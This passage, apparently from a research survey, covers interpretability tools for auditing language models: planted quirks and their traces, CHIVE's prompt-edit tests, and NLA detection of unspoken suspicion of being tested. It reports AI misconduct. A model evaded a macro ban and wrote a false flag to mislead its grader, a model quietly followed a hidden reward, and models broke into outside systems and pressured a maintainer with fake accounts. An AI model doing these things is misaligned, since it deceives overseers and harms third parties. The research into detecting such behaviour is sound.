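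The logit lens and a related method called Patchscope were used to turn $\bar\delta_j$ into words. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt with a pattern of repeating words, so that the model names whatever the vector represents. At the best position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens concerned the subject of the fine-tuning. In a separate steering test, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks when it was steered with $\bar\delta_j$ and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

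An agent built on GPT-5 received these outputs and had to describe what the model had been trained to do. Other agents instead saw the model's normal answers to the same 20 everyday prompts. Some agents could also ask the fine-tuned model and the original a limited number of questions. Another language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5.

| Information for the agent | Questions allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
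|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Normal answers | 50 | 39% | 1% |

White-box tools had no advantage of this size in AuditBench. But an agent can get a grade of 2 there by identifying only the general subject. For a false-fact model, "cake baking" is enough, even if the agent never learns that the model gives the wrong oven temperature.

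The traces seem specific to narrow training. Ordinary chat training left almost none, and more realistic training for a specialised field left weaker ones. Minder and colleagues also compared some of the fine-tuned chat models with the versions from before any chat training. The difference then included everything the model had learned about being an assistant, yet the agent identified the planted subject about as well as before.

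They suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents slightly better by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's:

$$\tilde h = h^{\text{tuned}} + \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}\Big(h^{\text{original}} - h^{\text{tuned}}\Big).$$

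This made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. It made two of them better at predicting ordinary text, as the overfitting explanation predicts. The third got slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but replacing almost any part of that model's activations had a similar effect.

The obvious remedy is to mix in unrelated text. *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces*, a forum post about the work, argues that a constant bias towards the subject is no longer the best solution if the model sees unrelated text from the start. The researchers kept 40,000 planted documents and added up to 80,000 ordinary ones. Even 4,000 ordinary documents weakened the traces considerably, and with 40,000, no agent reached an average grade above 2. However, mixing also made the models believe the false facts less, most of all in the smallest Llama model. Some of the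 drop in readability may therefore have occurred because the planting partly failed.

### Matching the strength of the behaviour

A behaviour that a model shows more often is likely to be easier to find. Suppose a tool identifies a fixation on submarines in most models trained on documents but in few trained on conversations. If the models trained on documents mention submarines in 90% of military conversations and the others in 30%, the difference in the tool's results may come entirely from how often the behaviour appears, rather than from how the two kinds of training store it.

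Szablewski and colleagues controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three quirks in OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models with about a billion parameters each. The quirks were a set of eight false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

Six of the seven training methods start from a finished model. They use documents, conversations or DPO, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, plants the quirk during OLMo's normal post-training, whose data are public. The researchers changed or added less than 2.5% of the roughly 378,000 preference pairs, for example by rewriting the preferred answer to a food question so that it recommends an Italian dish. This approximates post-training data that happened to favour the quirk. Gemma's training data are not public, so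 the researchers added a round of OLMo's DPO training and planted the quirk there.

Combining seven methods, three quirks and two base models gives 42 models. Another 14 repeat the OLMo cake experiments with the training data in a different order, and five use newly generated submarine data, for a total of 61.

The researchers used a language model to judge how often each model showed its quirk in answers to 435 relevant prompts. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until models with the same quirk showed it at similar rates, about 30% for cakes, 12% for Italian food and 77% for submarines. Nearly all were within 6 percentage points of the model with integrated planting. On unrelated prompts, the quirks appeared in 0.14% of answers on average.

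The researchers also gave the models' ordinary answers to a language model that had not been told about the quirk. It could often identify the quirk in OLMo models that had learned about submarines from documents, so the researchers left document-trained submarine models out of the main results. AuditBench did not match its models for strength of behaviour in this way, which may explain some of the differences it found between training types.

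### How much the scores varied

The table shows results for the logit lens on the OLMo models. The researchers applied the lens to activation differences, as Minder and colleagues had done, and added up the probabilities of the quirk-related tokens among the top 100. Each figure comes from the best of three layers. Many of the smallest values are no higher than noise.

| Training method | Cakes | Italian food | Submarines |
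|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.20% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| DPO | 0.07% | 0.9% | 20.8% |
| DPO, mixed | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| Conversations | 0.04% | 0.09% | 68.7% |
| Conversations, mixed | 0.01% | 0.10% | 16.2% |
| Documents | 2.4% | 0.04% | left out |
| Documents, mixed | 2.1% | 0.12% | left out |

For the submarine quirk, the score varies by a factor of 20 between models that show the quirk about equally often. The ranking of the planting methods also depends on the quirk. Conversations gave the most readable submarine model, documents the most readable cake models, and integrated planting the most readable Italian food model.

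Activation oracles and steering gave somewhat more consistent results. With both tools, integrated planting produced the least or second-least readable model for almost every quirk on both base models. In the oracle test, the researchers gave the oracle activation differences from 20 unrelated prompts, and a language model that did not know the quirk tried to name it from the oracle's descriptions.

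The submarine quirk was generally harder to read when it was planted with newly generated data than with data adapted from existing collections, although the models showed it about as often. Switching from OLMo to Gemma sometimes changed how the methods ranked. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the results. The researchers checked this only for the cake quirk.

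Activation oracles and the logit lens generally did better when they could compare the model with its original. In the conversation-trained submarine model, the logit lens put 68.7% of its probability on relevant tokens when applied to the activation difference, and about 0.001% when applied to the model's own activations at the same layer. Developers often have earlier versions of their models, but an earlier version may already have the behaviour an auditor is looking for.

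### Distilled students

Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 models by distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's answers. The teachers were either models with planted quirks or ordinary models instructed to show one. Each student started from a different base model than its teacher, because a student can pick up its teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated data when they share a base. The researchers again matched how often the models showed the quirk.

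Activation oracles led to the right quirk in 41.1% of judgements on the trained models and 16.3% on their students. The rate was lowest for students of DPO-trained teachers, at 5.6%, compared with 21.7% for students of document-trained teachers and 28.9% for students of conversation-trained ones. Distilling from a model that had learned the quirk through DPO after its normal training gave a rate of 6.0%, lower than the 10.8% for integrated planting, and took far less computing power.

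The researchers suggest that the quirk stands out in planted data because the style is unnatural, whereas a student sees the quirk only in its teacher's ordinary writing. Dilution may also matter, because they did not select answers that showed the quirk. Only about an eighth of the food answers used to train a student of the Italian food model showed it. Distillation doesn't always hide a quirk, though. Students of instructed teachers were among the easiest to read, but some of them also showed the quirk more often on unrelated prompts, so the comparison is confounded.

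### Too little signal from SAEs

The researchers tested SAEs on 12 of the Gemma models but left the results out of their main comparison. They took the latents whose activity had increased the most compared with the original model and counted how many had labels related to the quirk. To estimate noise, they counted labels related to submarines in the Italian food models and labels related to Italian food in the submarine models. On general prompts, only one of the 12 models scored above the noise (6.2% against 5.7%).

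On prompts about military topics, all five submarine models scored above it. An auditor who already suspected a military topic might therefore have found the submarines. But the researchers used only one public SAE, with about 16,000 latents and labels from Neuronpedia, and estimated the noise from seven scores. This is weak evidence about SAEs in general, though it fits the AuditBench results, where public labels and general prompts also gave the agent little help.

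### Does mixing in other data hide a behaviour?

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues used equal amounts of unrelated data and quirk data and found no consistent effect, even though this was ten times the proportion that had made a clear difference in the earlier study. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo, mixing made the quirk much harder to read in two, much easier in two, and made little difference in four.

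The two studies' results conflict less than this suggests, because Minder and colleagues did not use activation oracles. With the logit lens, which both groups used, mixing tended to make quirks harder to read in the Lottery models too. The steering results were too sparse to be conclusive.

The amount of training also differed. Minder and colleagues used 40,000 planted documents, while the document-trained OLMo models in the Lottery used between 224 and 1,440 texts. Minder and colleagues had found that training on fewer documents also weakens the traces, so the Lottery models may have had less overfitting for mixing to remove. Matching the models on how often they showed the cake quirk may also have offset some of the effect of mixing. The OLMo model with mixed DPO data trained on 13,504 pairs, half of them about cakes, to show the quirk as often as the unmixed model did after 2,688.

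*How to train your model organism* advises against mixing in chat data for a different reason. In all six comparisons on clinical models with planted biases, mixing made the model's written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's, because the model had picked up the style of the added conversations, such as frequent bullet points. Even without mixing, the models' activations showed almost no trace of the planted bias, so there was little for mixing to remove. Researchers therefore need to check for traces in each new set of models, since neither adding nor leaving out unrelated data guarantees realistic models.

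### Is a harder model more realistic?

Low readability can also be a sign of damage to the model. *How to train your model organism* re-examined 19 of the Lottery models and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (ρ = 0.76) and chat quality (ρ = 0.61). Some models showed a quirk as often as others but rambled or repeated themselves in ordinary conversation. With only 19 models and three quirks, part of the correlation may come from the quirks themselves. Still, models that show a quirk equally often can differ in other ways, and Szablewski and colleagues suspect this is true of their own models.

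Damage can distort the comparison with black-box methods too. Some of the models that Zhong and colleagues trained to answer only yes or no give no explanation when an auditor asks for one. Questioning such a model looks useless, though it might work well on a model with the same hidden rule and intact conversation. *How to train your model organism* recommends DPO, followed by moving the weights part of the way back towards the original:

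$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{planted}}.$$

For one clinical model that favours aggressive treatment for young patients, reducing $q$ from 1 to 0.8 restored some of the model's lost abilities and left the bias as strong as before.

Even a capable model with a well-hidden quirk may not resemble one that acquired a behaviour naturally. None of these studies compares planted behaviours with natural ones, so they don't show which training method comes closest. The case for integrated planting is the strongest, because it uses nearly the same data and procedure as normal post-training. But it changes only one stage of training, and Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours from earlier stages to be even harder to detect.

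Easily readable models could also be realistic in some cases. Cloud and Slocum point out that companies let customers fine-tune models on narrow data, and that a model with a secret plan might represent that plan even when it is irrelevant. A reader of their post objected that all training except pretraining on web text is narrow and has similar side effects in the models companies release. However, ordinary chat training left almost no trace, which counts against the strong form of that objection.

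The Lottery is also limited by its small models and harmless quirks. Models with a billion parameters are probably too small for sophisticated deception. Minder and colleagues found traces in models with up to 32 billion parameters, so planted concepts can be readable in larger models too, but nobody has repeated the matched comparison at that size. Quirks about submarines and cakes also involve distinctive words, which suits tools that output words. Those tools may do worse than the Lottery suggests at detecting a habit of misleading users, which has no distinctive vocabulary.

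### One recipe is one draw

Repeating a test on models made in the same way can't show how the tool would do on models made differently. If a benchmark uses $m$ training recipes and $n$ runs per recipe, the standard error of a tool's average score is roughly

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{recipe}}^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{mn}},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{recipe}}$ is the spread between recipes and $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ the spread between runs. Suppose these are 20 and 5 percentage points. A hundred runs on one recipe leave an error of 20 points, while a single run on each of five recipes reduces it to about 9. Szablewski and colleagues accordingly advise benchmark builders to use many recipes, include distilled students, and match and report how often each model shows its behaviour.

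The Lottery results suggest that planting recipes affect some tools more than others, which can change the tools' ranking as well as their scores. For Italian food on OLMo, the logit lens scored higher with integrated planting than with any other recipe, while activation oracles and steering had some of their lowest scores on the same model. A benchmark made only of such models would favour the logit lens, and one made of models trained on conversations could well favour activation oracles.

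## Explaining and debugging behaviour that nobody planted

Most faults that developers have to explain arose by accident, so there is no planted answer to compare an explanation with. But developers can still test what an explanation predicts. For example, if a model misreads a piece of code because of the variable names, renaming the variables should stop the error. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues use this idea to test interpretability tools on natural behaviours, with a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

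### How CHIVE finds a cause

CHIVE runs a language model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, searches the responses for unexpected behaviour that appears in at least 30% of them. It then writes a yes-or-no question for checking whether a single response shows the behaviour.

Next, an Opus agent investigates the cause. In each experiment, it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and another model uses the same question to count how often the behaviour appears. After 10 to 15 experiments, the agent writes an explanation. The researchers keep only the explanations that a judge model considers well supported. Each investigation costs one or two dollars.

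In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B had to explain an animation script that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number $u$ by "max", rounds down and adds "min":

$$\text{randomNum}(\text{max}, \text{min}) = \lfloor \text{max} \cdot u \rfloor + \text{min}, \qquad 0 \le u < 1.$$

For randomNum(10, 2), the rounded part is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma traced these steps correctly but then gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in 1 of 30 when the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b". The table shows approximate error rates for this edit and others.

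| Edit | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Renamed "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Only "max" renamed | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed | 7% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added that explains both parameters | 73% |
| User asks Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |

The error is common only when both names suggest the ends of a range, and the surrounding code makes no difference. This convincingly explains when Gemma goes wrong, and the agent worked it out without looking at any activations. It doesn't explain what happens inside the network, but CHIVE doesn't try to explain that.

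Editing the prompt can also reveal causes that a model's written reasoning leaves out. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* as one of the two in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned how popular the show was. The show was also first on the list. When the agent moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

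### Predicting the effect of an edit

To test interpretability tools, Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and false if it had changed it by at most 15. The false claims are plausible because each describes an edit that the agent had chosen to try. For Gemma, they kept 1,294 of 4,433 claims after removing those with vague causes, effects that did not replicate or edits that changed several things at once.

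A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and gave the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also call one of three tools up to five times. With the first, it could ask an activation oracle about a passage. With the other two, it could choose up to 32 tokens per call and get either NLA descriptions or the labels of the 15 most active SAE latents for each token. The table gives the AUROC on the Gemma claims, including repeats with two other predictors.

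| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | NLA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and the NLA and the SAE made Gemini significantly worse.

The tools changed Opus's answers, mostly by making it more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had none. This works out to an overall fall from about 73.5% to 71.5%.

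The researchers tried hard to find a setting in which the tools would help, but found none. They changed the number of calls and tokens, gave the predictor the NLA's description of every token in short transcripts, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings. They also repeated the test on Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning, and on the unfiltered claims.

On Qwen with written reasoning, the tools did not help even when the researchers kept only the claims about which the predictor had been unsure. This restriction addresses the possibility that the transcript had made the task too easy, and it lowered the transcript-only AUROC from 0.87 to 0.78.

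### Clues without a cause

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour. The NLA descriptions that the predictor had requested presented one as causing the other for only three of these claims (0.6%). Checking every token in the transcript raised the share to 1.2%.

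Vaguer clues were more common, appearing for 47% of the edits that mattered and 30% of those that did not. On their own, the clues predicted the right answer with an AUROC of 0.60, but adding them to the predictions from the transcript changed their AUROC by only 0.001. The predictor could evidently get nearly all of this information from the transcript.

Two examples from earlier runs show why the descriptions are hard to use. In the first, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt said that the chatbot had to answer in natural language. The NLA descriptions did not mention the difference between models that generate text and models that only encode it. The predictor correctly predicted that stating this requirement would not help.

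In the second case, a user asked for a story based on a headline about a television star who "Gave The Crew More Than Expected". Gemma wrote about secret donations to charity. Replacing "Crew" with "Fans" stopped this, but the NLA's description of the word "Crew" did not mention charity. The predictor again concluded that the edit would not matter, but this time it was wrong. If a concept is missing from a description, the model may not represent it there, or the NLA may have left it out.

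### Why planted quirks may be easier to find

The same kinds of tool had helped in some audits of fine-tuned models. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because a planted quirk shows up as a concept that is absent from the prompt. If a model is hiding a secret word, an auditor can look at the concepts active when the reply begins and pick out one that the prompt doesn't mention. The randomNum prompt contains the words "max" and "min", so we would expect to find them in the activations whether or not they cause the error. The auditor needs to know which of the prompt's many concepts is responsible.

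An audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fits this explanation. They gave an agent an NLA for the Anthropic model that secretly exploits errors in reward models. The agent could prompt the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read the NLA's descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. The concept stood out because the recipe request didn't mention reward models. Agents with the NLA found the root cause even without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. But the NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so it had already learned from the planted documents. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained those documents, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing.

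The explanation is plausible, but the two kinds of test also differ in other ways. An auditing agent has to discover an unknown behaviour, while CHIVE's predictor judges a claim about a known one. CHIVE identifies causes by editing prompts, and its filters favour behaviours with one clear cause that an edit can change. A behaviour that comes from mislabelled training data and appears whatever the prompt says would produce few true claims. So the finding that natural causes are already in the prompt partly follows from how the researchers chose the behaviours. Running the same prediction test on models with planted quirks would show how much of the difference comes from planting.

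### Is the test fair to the tools?

The predictor could read activations but not change them, which rules out steering and other methods that test causes directly. Karvonen and colleagues argue that editing the prompt would reveal the answer and that changing the activations would nearly reveal it. The restriction is reasonable for a prediction test, but it limits the result to tools that read activations. The researchers also suggest that finding a cause may require tracing a model's weights or circuits.

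They also don't know how well a perfect tool would do, since some edits may have effects that nobody can predict without running them. Another of their experiments suggests there was at least a little room for improvement. They trained two Qwen models on tens of thousands of claims about the models' own behaviour. On unfiltered claims, the smaller model's AUROC was 0.015 higher than that of Opus reading the transcript, and the larger model's was 0.033 higher.

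A Llama model trained on the same claims about Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, so the trained models weren't necessarily observing their own internals. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words was less successful. The explanations helped weak models make predictions but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

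Anyone could answer CHIVE's questions by running the edit, so the test is only a proxy for questions that nobody can check. The researchers defend it by pointing out that many of the edits concern how a model interprets its input, such as an ambiguous sentence, so the test is somewhat related to internal representations.

However, their explanation of the result weakens the proxy for one important use, detecting when a model silently suspects that it is being tested. That suspicion may be a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. In that respect it is more like a planted quirk than the randomNum error, and reading activations might work better. CHIVE is stronger evidence against using these tools to decide which part of a prompt caused a behaviour.

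### Can the tools suggest what to test?

Even an unreliable tool may be useful for suggesting hypotheses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe several cases of this, including some from Anthropic's pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. They suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. The word "vodka" in the prompt was probably not the cause, because the descriptions mentioned Russian before that word and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". The researchers found the same pattern in four other languages. They suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English and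 left the answers in the original language, and they later found training data that matched.

In another test, the model had to use a calculator tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could look like deception. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much SAE-style features affect an output, supported this account.

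In a third case, the model kept writing a wrong answer, such as 48, even though its own calculations gave 24. The researchers already suspected that the model had memorised problems with wrong answers, and they used the NLA to investigate. The hypothesis therefore did not come from the tool.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether anyone needed an NLA to think of these explanations. They described each behaviour without its cause and asked two Claude models, both trained before the NLA work came out, for five possible causes. The table shows how many of ten attempts included the cause reported in the NLA study. The test also included an example in which the NLA showed Opus 4.6 planning a rhyme before writing the line.

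| Behaviour | Opus 4.1, first guess | Opus 4.1, first three | Opus 4.5, first guess | Opus 4.5, first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the wrong language | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Ignores the tool's result | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Plans a rhyme | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Repeats a wrong answer | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

They expect that a leading model could nearly always guess roughly the right cause of an unexpected behaviour within 10 to 100 attempts. If so, the harder job is deciding which guess is right, and CHIVE tests this.

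This reply is strong but has a few weaknesses. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have affected what they chose to mention. There were also only four cases. Checking 100 guesses may be a lot of work if each requires a search through training data, so a tool that ranks the right guess first would help even if a person would have thought of that guess too. But nobody measured whether the NLA saved work. The four cases show that NLAs can contribute to successful debugging, but not that debugging would have failed without them.

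### Suspicions that a model does not write down

The hardest cases to check involve reasoning that a model leaves out of its written output. During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, one task prohibited macros (commands that stand for longer pieces of code). The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA descriptions presented this line as a trick to mislead a grader, which the model's written output never mentioned. A careful reader of the code could also have noticed that the line was false, but might not have known whom it was meant to mislead.

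To test whether such descriptions affect behaviour, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for an odd one. It almost always gave an even number and did not mention the reward. The researchers edited the NLA's description at one token so that it mentioned a penalty instead of a reward. They then used the NLA's second model, $R$, to turn both versions back into activations, and took the difference:

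$$\Delta = R(\text{edited description}) - R(\text{original description}).$$

Adding a multiple of $\Delta$ to the activation at that token increased the frequency of odd answers more than adding a random vector did. Since the edit did not mention odd numbers, this is good evidence that the description captured something about the reward that influenced the answer. The behaviour was fragile, though, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

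They also used NLAs to look for cases where the model suspected a test without saying so. They sampled 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 NLA descriptions referred to a test. This flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, or 4%. The share of flagged transcripts was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model had never written that it might be in a test. The share rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the share or left it unchanged.

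These results suggest that the measure is related to the model's suspicion, but it misses some cases. In a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested in more transcripts than the NLA flagged. Even tokens right next to these remarks had descriptions that did not mention a test.

The researchers did not compare the NLA with a linear probe or with asking the model afterwards. They argue that a model might lie when asked, or notice only then that it had been in a test. Both are good reasons to look for another method, but they don't show that the NLA is more accurate.

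The compute required also limits how widely people can use NLAs. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so the researchers consider it impractical to run one on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Real audits often involve longer transcripts. The researchers recommend trusting general themes over specific details, and trusting claims more when they recur at several tokens.

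### A feature that makes a model withhold answers

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a more mechanical success with another behaviour that nobody planted. The researchers gave 129 two-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence saying the user wanted to use the answer to do harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing.

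The researchers traced the errors to attention, which lets a model draw on information from earlier tokens. Features that detect harm interacted with a feature for refusal, and together they reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Steering against the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%.

Removing the harmful sentence shows that it causes the errors. The features explain how it does so, and the steering result supports that explanation. These are preliminary results from one small model in an artificial setting. A difference-in-means direction for refusal might also restore the accuracy, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the explanation than for the claim that fixing the behaviour requires learned features.

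### Comparing two versions of a model

Developers also have to find out what changed between two versions of a model, often without knowing what to look for. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two methods that need only the models' answers. For each pair of models, they collected answers to 1,000 real user prompts.

In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and the system groups similar differences and summarises each group. The other method passes the answers through a separate model with an SAE and looks for latents that fire more often on one model's answers. This second method doesn't use the activations of the models being compared, so it tests SAEs as a way of analysing text.

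Each method produces hypotheses such as "model A uses more tables". On 500 new prompts, a judge decided whether each hypothesis applied and, if so, whether it named the right model. If $n$ is the number of prompts, $n_{\text{right}}$ the number of correct cases and $n_{\text{wrong}}$ the number with the wrong model, then

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{n_{\text{right}} + n_{\text{wrong}}}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{n_{\text{right}}}{n_{\text{right}} + n_{\text{wrong}}}.$$

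Earlier work had combined how often a hypothesis applies and how often it is right when it does into one score, which can be misleading. A hypothesis that applies to 3.4% of prompts and is always right gives a net difference of 3.4 percentage points. So does one that applies to every prompt and is right 51.7% of the time, although it is hardly better than a coin toss.

The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency in all three comparisons. One comparison was between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with no planted difference. Both methods found that the newer version used more tables, and a direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. The simpler method described this as using tables to organise information, while the SAE method described it as using more vertical bars and hyphens. The first description is easier to act on, but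 the SAE method was more explicit about an increase in mathematical notation.

The other two comparisons used models with planted behaviours. Both methods detected that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, but only the simpler method detected that the model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68. Neither method detected a Gemma model's hidden assumption that its user was a woman, because this assumption rarely affected its answers to the prompts. Instead, they found side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers.

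Cywiński and colleagues found the assumed gender by giving an auditor SAE labels from the model's own activations, though the auditor knew it was looking for a gender. White-box tools may therefore have an advantage when a difference leaves little trace in the text. For differences that do appear in the text, Kempf and colleagues' results give little reason to build an SAE first. Their scores cover only the differences that a method reports, so they don't measure how many real differences both methods missed.

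### How developers use the tools now

Anthropic uses interpretability to assess new models and reports some of the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. Karvonen and colleagues note that the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 describe using interpretability tools on questions with no known answer, such as whether a model suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested, or whether it is thinking about its grader. The cards usually include a warning not to rely too heavily on these results.

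Some of this work uses simple methods. For its audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic found a direction by comparing the model's activations on a prompt that announced a test with those on a similar prompt that did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how Anthropic then steered the model away from this direction in nine alignment evaluations. Steering reduced suspicion in the three evaluations where the unsteered model had shown a noticeable amount. Auditors can use this method to check whether a model behaves worse when it is less suspicious of being tested. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cites Anthropic's earlier work on evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5 as an influence on his team's change of research direction.

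In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its production monitors already build on tools that translate activations into text, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The team made this change partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. If this continues, reading the transcript will become a weaker baseline, and white-box tools could become more useful without becoming more accurate.

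The team also helps to investigate real incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. To look for further cases, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The review found the same four incidents but no others that were as serious. The search relied on text, so interpretability would have helped to explain the incidents rather than find them.

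Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines another set of cases, the 9 of 43 test runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond the test's limits. In the worst of these, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

Lindsey says that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" and which parts of its situation drove its decisions. Investigators can test which parts mattered by changing the situation and rerunning the model, as CHIVE does, and the CHIVE results suggest doing this before reading activations. This may be difficult for an incident that involved many steps on the open internet, because investigators would first have to rebuild the systems the model attacked.
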